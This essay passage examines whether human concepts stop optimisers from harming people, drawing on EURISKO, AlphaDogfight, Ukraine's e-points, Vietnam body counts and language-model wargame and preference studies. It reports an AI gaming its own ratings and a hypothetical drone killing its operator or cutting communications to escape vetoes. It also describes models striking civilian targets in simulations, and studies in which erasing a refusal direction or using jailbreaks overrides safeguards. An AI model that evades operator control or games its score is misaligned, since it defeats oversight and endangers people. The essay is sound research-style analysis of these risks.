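A better-known story is that EURISKO sank its own damaged ships. Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, quotes Lenat as saying that it did this in the 1982 tournament, where new rules rewarded agility and damaged ships slowed the fleet. Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention this, though it describes the 1982 fleet as very fast and completely unarmoured, which fits the story. Gladwell's article appeared 27 years after the tournament. It also describes the 1981 ships as having no defence, which contradicts the paper, as jonoff, a commenter on an internet forum, pointed out. Lenat may have mixed up the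 two fleets in his memory. Outsiders could do little to check, because the code remained unreleased until his death in 2023, according to the EURISKO entry edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox on the discussion site LessWrong.

The sacrifices in the first-hand account are weak evidence that a concept of a person would have prevented them. The runner-up in 1981 was a human with a similar, less extreme fleet. He knew what a crew was and that this one was imaginary. Lenat also knew this, and he read the program's results every morning, removed rules he thought were mistaken and claimed about 60% of the credit for the win.

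Changing the tournament's rules might have saved more ships than giving EURISKO a new concept. If losses had carried over between battles, the fleet would have entered its second battle with 46 ships instead of 96, so a design that preserved ships would have had an advantage. EURISKO could have discovered this without learning anything about the people aboard.

The case does show how thoroughly an optimiser can exploit whatever its rules leave out. Lenat says that the program found loopholes in the game instead of insights into naval warfare, and that its lack of common sense helped. One of the rules it invented also exploited the program's own ratings, rising almost to the top of the scale by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable ideas.

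### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest in simulated air combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an AI agent from Heron Systems defeated the agents of seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) describes how the agent won. It turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing its gun, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, US pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. These rules prevent accidents and reflect a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

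The agent had no training partner to protect and, unless the simulation included wreckage, no reason to avoid it. It scored 213 kills against the other companies' agents and died 16 times, so its own deaths made up about 7% of the kills in those fights. A human pilot with a 7% risk of death in each fight would have about a 48% chance of surviving ten.

The risk matters much less if no one is aboard the aircraft. Peter Singer, a defence analyst at the think tank New America, told the Center that such aircraft could draw enemy fire away from human pilots. An agent that gives no weight to its own survival could therefore save lives. But the Pentagon also wants pilots to fly alongside computer "wingmen", and the 500-foot rule would then protect those pilots.

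Designers could write that protection into the score without giving the agent a concept of a person, by deducting points for every second it spent within 500 feet of a friendly aircraft. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron Systems, said the agent could be adjusted to give its own safety more priority. This is a fairly good case for the view that limits can replace concepts, because distance between aircraft is easy to measure and closely related to the danger.

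The 2020 AlphaDogfight simulation provides little evidence about harm to civilians because it contained two fighters and nobody on the ground. According to Aviation Today (2020), the agent also had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. A successor flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, according to the encyclopedia article *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, but the head-on attacks occurred in the 2020 simulation.

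### Hamilton's thought experiment

The story of an AI drone that killed its operator to score more points was a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a London conference in 2023, and many listeners and news outlets mistook it for a real simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that he later said he "mis-spoke" and that the Air Force said it had run no such simulation.

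In the story, a drone earns points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator sometimes tells it to hold fire. The drone kills the operator. Its trainers then penalise it for this, so it destroys the communications tower that carries the orders. Hamilton called this a plausible outcome. The story is not evidence of what a real drone would do, but a drone scored this way would earn more points by blocking the orders to hold fire.

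Suppose the drone can reach ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it ignores the vetoes. If killing the operator is the only way to avoid the vetoes, the penalty for doing so must exceed 30 points for obedience to score higher.

The penalty also has to be large enough for the number of vetoes. A 50-point penalty is enough when the operator vetoes three sites, because the drone then scores 50 by killing the operator and 70 by obeying. If the operator vetoes six, obeying scores only 40, so killing the operator again gives the higher score. The penalty applies only to killing the operator, so the drone could still destroy the tower and score 100. If the trainers penalised that as well, it could fly behind a hill where the radio does not reach.

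| What the drone does | Points from sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys three vetoes | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Flies out of radio range | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The trainers might instead give the drone points for each veto it obeys. At 10 points per veto, obeying and disobeying both earn 100, so attacking the operator gains nothing. At 11 points, obeying earns 103, but the drone could earn 110 by proposing ten unsuitable targets and having them all vetoed. The points for a veto have to match the value of each target very closely, or they create a new reason to manipulate the operator.

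In the story, the drone would have no reason to attack its operator if it could not fire without positive approval for each strike. Killing the operator would earn it nothing from the remaining sites, while waiting for seven approvals would earn it 70 points. It would still have a reason to mislead the operator, because leaving residents out of its reports could get it more approvals.

Hamilton's imaginary drone would need to model people in more detail than EURISKO did, since it must predict that the operator will veto some strikes, but it gives the operator's life no weight. Suppose the trainers deducted 1 point for each human death, and the operator had vetoed the three sites because each had 12 residents nearby. Each of those strikes would then score 10 − 12 = −2, so the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator, destroying the tower or flying behind the hill.

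A general concept of a person can thus replace several separate penalties, provided that the score uses it and the drone recognises the residents. But it would not cover every veto. If the operator had spared a site for diplomatic reasons, the drone would still gain 10 points by evading the order.

### Points for kills in Ukraine

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, known as e-points, gives military units points for confirmed hits on Russian soldiers and equipment. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1, an official online market that supplements the army's ordinary supplies. By April 2026, about 95% of Ukraine's drone units had joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

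The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a republished Washington Post report, says that the point values are classified but that an infantryman appears to be worth 12 points, the figure Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, gave on social media in 2025. Enemy drone pilots are worth about twice as much. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that Ukraine's National Guard had accumulated more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million. At that rate, a point buys about $115 of equipment, and killing an infantryman earns a unit nearly $1,400 worth.

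The government changes the point values to steer what units attack. In autumn 2025 it doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. If a vehicle is worth 40 points, a crew used to have to kill or gravely wound seven soldiers to match it, and now needs only four. In December 2026 the ministry announced that air defence units would earn five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered attack drone as for a slower, propeller-driven one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

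Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to the office of the President of Ukraine (2026). Fedorov said about 240,000 of these were soldiers killed or seriously wounded, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026). UA.NEWS's *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) reports ministry totals for 2026 of more than 2 million targets hit by 17 November, including more than 320,000 soldiers.

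It is hard to tell how much of this the points caused. *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that Fedorov credits the higher value for soldiers with producing results. Official figures show soldiers killed or seriously wounded rising from an average of 20,000 a month in 2025 to about 35,000 in December. But Russia was also sending small groups of infantry forward and keeping its vehicles back, and soldiers have less cover in winter. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, told the Post that the battlefield had dictated the change in points. If so, units might have attacked more soldiers even without it.

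The later figures do not show a continuing rise. Drones killed or wounded 32,739 soldiers in September 2026, slightly fewer than the ministry reported for December, according to General Staff figures in The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The share of drone targets that were soldiers also fell, from 29% in 2025 to about 16% in 2026, as the number of other targets grew much faster. All these numbers come from one side in the war. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the wounded from the dead.

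### What the videos verify

To earn points, a unit must submit at least two videos of each hit, and specialists at Brave1 check them. The Post describes a pair of videos from April 2026. In the first, a Russian soldier notices a drone that has almost reached him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run, and the second shows his body in the field.

Raised hands can signal surrender, but running away usually does not, and a panicking soldier may do both. The law of war protects him if he has clearly surrendered. A video can confirm that a drone hit him without showing whether he had. Public descriptions of how reviewers check these videos cover whether a hit took place, but not whether reviewers withhold points for an unlawful one.

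The programme rewards some ways of keeping people alive. According to press reports in 2025, capturing a soldier with the help of a drone earned 120 points, ten times as many as killing one. Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. If a failed capture earned nothing, a unit that cared only about points would attempt a capture rather than a kill whenever the chance of success was above 10%. Units have also earned points for evacuations, apparently by ground robot, since December 2025, according to hi-tech.ua.

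According to the same reports, wounding an infantryman earns 8 points and killing one earns 12. This smaller difference may have the opposite effect, because a second strike on a wounded man could earn more points. The law forbids such a strike if his wounds have left him unable to defend himself.

No public evidence shows that e-points have increased or reduced harm to civilians. The ministry's totals include soldiers, vehicles, air defences, command posts and warehouses, but not civilians hit by mistake. Units earn no points for hitting civilians, and comparatively few civilians remain in the zone near the front where most drones operate. But a car carrying villagers can look much like one carrying soldiers, and the published descriptions mention no deduction for civilian deaths. The extra points for intercepting attack drones may well save civilians, since Russia uses such drones against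 Ukrainian cities.

Seeing civilians on camera does not by itself protect them either. In 2025 UN investigators concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with short-range drones in Kherson province and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The drone operators could see their victims on video. Their conduct is evidence that recognising a civilian does not stop someone who wants to kill one, though it is not evidence about e-points.

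The Ukrainian videos may also shape future software. Euromaidan Press reports that officials are using the programme's data to train AI models. Units submit videos of hits because hits earn points, but they have no such reason to submit a video of an attack that a pilot cancelled after recognising a farmer. If a targeting model were trained only on the submitted videos, its training data would therefore contain many examples of targets but almost none of people who should be spared. Developers could correct this by also collecting recordings of cancelled attacks.

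### The body count in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the United States used a cruder score, the number of enemy dead, because territory was a poor measure of progress without a stable front line. General William Westmoreland hoped to reach a "crossover point", where the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. President Volodymyr Zelensky set a similar goal in January 2026, when he called 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level" because they would exceed Russia's reinforcements.

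Body counts influenced officers' careers, and some units offered leave or beer to soldiers who killed the most. But someone had to decide which of the dead had been fighters, and a dead farmer could be counted as one and raise a unit's score. Philip Caputo, a former Marine lieutenant, recalled the rule of thumb in his 1977 memoir *A Rumor of War*: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC" (Viet Cong).

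The most notorious case is the massacre at My Lai in March 1968, when US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers. The army initially reported a victory with 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons. The body count gave officers a ready way to report the dead villagers as enemy killed, but it did not by itself cause the massacre, and many units under the same pressure committed nothing like it.

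The 9th Infantry Division's Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, raised similar doubts on a larger scale. The division claimed 10,899 enemy killed but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The army said that many guerrillas carried no weapon and that aircraft had killed many others at night. An internal army inquiry later estimated that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. If so, roughly half or more of the division's score came from people it was supposed to protect.

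When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61% said that the body count was often inflated, and only 2% considered it a valid measure of progress. Historians disagree about how many of the counted dead were civilians. Guenter Lewy assumed about a third in his 1978 history, *America in Vietnam*, but nobody can recover the true figure from the reports.

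Ukraine's videos would prevent some of this, because a unit can't easily invent a body that two cameras have to record. Video does less to prevent misclassification, because a reviewer may have to judge from clothes and movement whether someone was a fighter. That judgement is easier near the front in Ukraine, where most people are soldiers in uniform, than it was in the Mekong Delta, where guerrillas often dressed like the farmers they lived among.

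### Having the concept and being scored on it

Having the concept of a person does not guarantee that people will protect civilians when their superiors reward something else. The soldiers in Vietnam had this concept, which EURISKO lacked. They could recognise a farmer, predict that he would run from a helicopter and understand what his death would mean to his family, yet some killed farmers and reported them as enemy dead. The officers who approved Lavender's targets also had the concept, and they reportedly worked within fixed allowances for civilian deaths.

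When a military score leaves people out, someone who values their lives can still protect them. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers out. No score rewarded him for this. He could act against the body count because he already valued the villagers' lives. EURISKO had no such values to weigh against its score, and neither would a targeting system that chose solely by points.

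Teaching machines human concepts may therefore not be enough to protect people. Thompson and the men he stopped all had the concept of a villager. He differed from them in the weight he gave to the villagers, his courage and perhaps his distance from what was happening on the ground. A machine could learn the concept from any amount of text or video without acquiring a reason to intervene as Thompson did.

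Changing a score, by contrast, can save lives without changing anyone's concepts. A drone pilot who has spent years killing Russian soldiers may take one prisoner to earn 120 points, and the prisoner survives whatever the pilot thinks of him. But this protection depends on the incentive remaining in place. If prisoner exchanges stopped, the ministry might cut the reward for a captive to 12 points or less, and a pilot with no other motive would lose a reason to spare him.

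### Writing doctrine into a reward

Military researchers have tried to make reinforcement-learning agents follow doctrine, the principles and procedures that guide how an army fights. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) describe such work at Airbus and in the German armed forces in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*. They warn that agents rewarded only for eliminating enemies may prioritise eliminating them over avoiding casualties or completing the mission.

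Their agent commands up to ten companies in a simulated ground battle. An operator gives it an objective in words, and during training each objective has its own reward. If there are several at once, the agent adds the rewards together with a weight for each:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ...

Möbius and colleagues showed that the same trained agent moved its companies differently when told to attack as quickly as possible than when told to lose as few of its own forces as possible. The second objective usually produced the better strategy. This is direct, though limited, evidence that changing an agent's objective can alter how it treats losses without changing its model of the battle. The researchers illustrate the difference with an example and do not report how many losses the second objective prevented.

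Civilians are missing from the agent's model as well as its rewards. Its inputs include tables of its own forces, enemy forces and available fire support, and an image of the terrain, but no table of civilians. It writes its orders with 22 symbols. Ten are digits and the others include "attack", "move", "artillery" and "enemy_entity", but none refers to a civilian, a village or a school. This is reasonable in a research simulation of tank battles, but changing the weights could not make such an agent protect civilians.

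An objective that spares soldiers may also spare civilians, or it may endanger them. Suppose an agent must take a position behind a village and has three plans.

| Plan | Hours | Own soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the village | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Go round it | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Shell the village, then drive through | 4 | 0 | 60 |

An agent told to attack quickly would drive through the village. An agent told to minimise its own side's losses would go round if it had only the first two plans to choose from, and its designers might conclude that this objective protects civilians. Once artillery became available, the agent would shell the village under the same objective. If the score deducted 1 point for each of its own soldiers killed and b points for each civilian killed, going round would beat shelling when 1 + 2b was less than 60b, which is true for any b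 above 1/58. A very small weight on civilian deaths is therefore enough in this example, but the score must include one and the agent must be able to estimate those deaths.

Designers can also restrict the agent's actions directly. Möbius and colleagues suggest changing the simulation to enforce fixed boundaries such as no-go areas. They already use a filter to stop the agent from giving orders to units that no longer exist. A similar filter could prevent it from shelling the village, even if shelling it would raise the score, but someone would have to mark the village on the map.

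Designing a reward becomes harder as an agent takes on more of a commander's work. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined the risks of using reinforcement learning for large military operations. They found that training is more complex to define precisely for broader applications, and they found no solution to all the challenges such an application would probably raise. A reward for stopping missiles at sea has to cover relatively few consequences, but one for a campaign might have to cover hospitals, water supplies, refugees and soldiers who surrender, with a weight for each and exceptions that depend on the others. Bunch and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon consider applying AI to smaller problems first.

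## Whether models that have the concepts act on them

The battle agent that Möbius and colleagues trained had no symbol for a village, so it could not have protected one. Large language models do have human-centred concepts. They can explain the duty of distinction, predict how a family will react to an air raid and describe what a child's death does to the parents. If having the concept of a person were enough to make a model value lives, these models should treat people well wherever they notice them. But if a model can have the concept without giving lives much weight, some models should recognise civilians correctly and harm them anyway.

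Researchers have tested whether models act on human-centred concepts mostly by asking them to choose which people live and by having them command imaginary states at war. A few experiments change a model's internal representations and measure the effect on its behaviour.

### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined repeated answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

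They then fitted a utility to each outcome. The utility of outcome x varies around an average μ_x, with variance σ_x², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

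To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied both the country and the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b.

Two such curves together give an exchange rate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, valued 1 Japanese life as much as roughly 10 American lives. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

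However, an exchange rate depends on the slope of the curves as well as the gap between their b values. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, one Japanese life is worth e^((b_J − b_US)/a) American lives, so the rate is 10 when the gap is 2.3 times a. If a is 1 and the variances add up to 1, a model with this rate saves one Japanese person instead of one American 99% of the time. If a is only 0.1, it does so 59% of the time, which is close to chance, yet the rate is still 10 to 1. This second model would also save 100 people rather than 10 only 59% of the time. Its main defect is that it barely responds to the number of people at stake. In a system that has to judge proportionality, that is arguably worse than valuing nationalities unequally.

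The logarithmic utility curve raises a similar concern, because saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100.

### How the rates change with the question

Forcing a model to choose can produce a ranking it would not otherwise give. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, but that a ranking of countries reappeared on a four-point scale with no neutral option. The exchange rates may therefore describe how GPT-4o breaks ties more than what it would choose if it were not forced to rank.

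Tie-breaking still matters where neutrality is impossible. Suppose two boats are sinking, a rescue service has one helicopter, and software picks which boat it reaches first. If the software always breaks the tie by nationality, people of the disfavoured nationality drown every time, even if the software would rate the two crews equally on a questionnaire.

Models also answer a question differently depending on the task it is part of. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and let the model reason briefly before it chose. The models ranked the 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the exchange rates between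 outcomes, including lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1. Rewording the question had much smaller effects.

More capable models were not more consistent across tasks. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on traits such as having cooler people or being more democratic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33 of 60 comparisons between two tasks showed a statistically significant difference, against 15 of 60 for the smallest model. The test measured opinions about countries, not lives, and none of the tasks was military. But the results give reason to doubt that a rate measured with a bare question would hold when a model drafts a strike plan.

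### Stated preferences and effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined whether a model's ranking of lives influences anything else it does. They first repeated the earlier procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes to be ranked were government policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

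The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promise.

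Over 8,400 pairs, the piece written after a promise of the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The margin of error, from 48.7% to 53.6%, includes the 50% expected by chance. Promising a highly ranked outcome did no better than promising nothing. Pieces written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell.

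This makes the 10-to-1 rate less alarming and a model's stated wish to save more people less reassuring, since a model may never act on either. But the test is indirect, because many people who care about human life would write much the same essay whichever charity received the prize. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore carry over to decisions that resemble the original choice but not to general effort, and choosing a target resembles that choice much more than writing an essay does.

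### Language models in nuclear crises

Wargames place models in situations where sparing people may put them at a disadvantage. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored each action by how far it escalated the conflict, not by how many civilians it would kill. In the same year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

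In Payne's own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions were ranked from complete surrender to full nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the ranking.

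In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The escalation ladder does not count deaths, so nobody can work out from these figures how many civilians each model would have killed.

The models' written reasoning is more informative about civilians. Payne found that Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as instruments. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. One turn before the deadline in a game it was about to lose, it chose several nuclear strikes on troops and supply sites in a disputed territory, while "explicitly avoiding population centers". The game's random-accident rule then turned the strikes into full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini threatened to launch its arsenal at the enemy's population centres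 unless the enemy stopped all operations.

Both models used the concept of a population centre, Gemini to make a threat and GPT-5.2 to restrict its targets. Civilians therefore had some weight in GPT-5.2's choice, but not enough to rule out weapons that could kill people living nearby.

This reading is uncertain because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. Gemini was playing State Beta, whose leader the game described to the models as unpredictable, so the threat may have been partly role-play. The game also rewarded territory and victory, and Payne calls its scenarios deliberately artificial. Other researchers continue to build such tests, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios about proliferation and arms control.

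### Choosing targets from a list

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulation to measure harm to civilians. A single model controlled six nations in a 14-turn air war. On each turn, every nation could take three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five strikes hit military targets, such as an airbase. Five hit "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station. The other five hit a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a civilian hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

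| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per run | Strikes on dual-use targets per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The list named each target plainly, so a failure to recognise a hospital cannot explain why a model bombed one. The models also distinguished between civilian and dual-use targets. Six nations with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions in a run. If they chose at random, about 42 would be strikes on civilian targets and another 42 would be strikes on dual-use ones. LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets at about a twelfth of the random rate, and Gemini-2.5 at about a forty-seventh. All three models struck dual-use targets at more than a third of the random rate. The models therefore gave the civilian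 category considerable weight, but did not treat strikes on civilian targets as prohibited.

Drinkall also estimated the deaths each strike might cause, using the average of three similar attacks in a database of real conflicts. A strike on a telecoms hub counted as 6 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. For dual-use and civilian strikes together, the average rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and strikes on civilian targets became more frequent. An absolute rule against striking civilian targets would have prevented those strikes throughout. The models seem instead to have treated civilian harm as one consideration that others could outweigh as a war went on, though the study does not establish the cause.

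The absolute numbers depend heavily on the design. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players for comparison. The only statistically reliable difference in the rate of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Drinkall collected the models' reasoning but left its analysis to later work, so the study cannot show whether a model that struck a refugee camp had first written about the refugees, or whether it was retaliating, following a plan or choosing carelessly.

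A software filter that removed the five civilian targets from the list would have prevented all of these strikes without changing any of the models. This is the most favourable case for external limits, because somebody had already labelled every target correctly. The filter would not have prevented the 15 to 17 strikes per run on ports, railways and power stations. Some of those might be lawful and others not, depending on how much the army relied on the target and how many civilians would suffer.

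### Changing the representation

A wargame shows what a model chose but not what its choice depended on. Mazeika and colleagues looked for an answer in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to those numbers, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the predictions came close to matching the utilities fitted from the models' choices. The activations therefore contain information about utility, but the probes don't show that the models use it.

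Intervening on a model's representations is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's representation of soccer with that of rugby, and its answer changed. A similar test could replace the representation of "civilians" with that of "soldiers" while a model plans a strike, leave the written briefing unchanged, and check whether the model chooses a different target. If the model still spared the civilians, something other than its representation of civilians must have been protecting them.

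The closest work concerns harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 chat models and found, in each, one direction in the activations that separated requests the model refused from those it answered. Erasing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

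That result leaves open whether the direction represents harmfulness or only refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a second direction, for harmfulness. Increasing it led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while increasing the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on how they represented harmfulness.

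These experiments are the most direct evidence against the idea that having a concept is enough to make a model act on it. In the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the concept of harm could remain while its usual effect on behaviour disappeared. But the evidence is narrow. "Harmful" here describes an instruction that a developer would want a model to refuse, not a person in danger, and writing a short refusal is much simpler than planning an air campaign.

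Mazeika and colleagues tried to move a model's values towards something people might endorse by changing its preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members drawn from US census data. The change reduced the model's political bias and carried over to scenarios outside the training data. This is promising for anyone who wants to adjust how much weight a model gives to lives, but Zhou and Ackerman's findings suggest checking whether the new preferences affect the model's actions as well as its stated choices.

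### Where trained restraint carries over

Some restraint seems to extend beyond the situations in which developers are likely to have trained it. In one version of Zhou and Ackerman's competition, the sponsor would fund a harmful cause. The researchers discarded refusals and compared the remaining pieces with ones written for no cause. Pieces for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time, and grant abstracts for those causes only 29.9%. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the researchers chose, but that training is unlikely to have included writing worse grant abstracts.

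The promise of saving lives did not improve the models' work, but the prospect of doing harm made it worse. This difference may reflect training more than the concepts involved. Developers train chat models extensively to avoid assisting harm, but it is less clear that they train them to work harder to help strangers. A targeting system would most need a reluctance to assist harm, though a system meant to warn officers about overlooked civilians would also need some motivation to help strangers.

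Restraint also appeared in Payne's games, which differ greatly from ordinary chatbot use. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. Claude used them in 86% of its games overall but never escalated to full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war either, though the accident rule caused it twice. Payne suspects the restraint comes from training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people consider harmless, but he cannot confirm this without access to the companies' methods.

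The same games show how such restraint can fail. As a deadline approached, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne concludes that training sets "thresholds, not absolute limits", which also fairly describes what Drinkall found. A safety test of GPT-5.2 without a deadline would have missed most of the danger.

Restraint was also a disadvantage in the games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Restraint that comes from a model's own weights therefore lasts only if the buyer also values it, because an army that chose between models by their results in such games might reject the more restrained one or train the restraint out of it.

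Direct orders to break the law are an easier case. Drinkall describes a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models explicitly unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. Most of the models refused, though they sometimes complied when a request used technical language or asked for code. Drinkall argues that refusing a flagrant order is useful but not enough, because war also involves doubtful cases and long sequences of decisions. A model might refuse to write an order to bomb a hospital but still select the hospital from a menu on the twelfth turn of a war game it is losing.

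### From simulated choices to real ones

Language models have already been used in real military planning. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) relays two press reports about the war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that US officials asked Claude for advice on targeting. Hours earlier, President Trump had blacklisted Claude's maker, Anthropic, for refusing to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Washington Post reported that the military was using Claude together with Maven to speed up battle planning. As Salvaggio relays them, the reports do not describe what Claude recommended or whether it mentioned the danger to civilians, so they cannot confirm or refute the simulations' results.

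Salvaggio argues that people can use humane language about war without showing restraint, and that such language may even make violence seem reasonable to those planning it. He asked a language model to describe, without euphemism, what happens when bombs hit children at school. The software immediately withdrew its answer for violating usage policies. One exchange proves little, but it illustrates how a safeguard meant to prevent harm can respond to descriptions of harm instead, and a planner who referred only to "the compound" might never trigger it.

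Simulations could exaggerate the danger. In them, the model plays a head of state, chooses from a list of actions that includes many strikes, and acts without anyone's approval. In most planning software, a language model drafts options and an officer decides. A model may also treat an obvious game as fiction, much as a novelist can write a murderer's part.

They could also understate it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that military AI often performs worse in combat than in exercises. Their examples include a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In Drinkall's simulation the word "hospital" was always correct. A deployed system would have to identify the hospital from images and old records, so recognition errors would add to any failure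 to give civilian harm enough weight.

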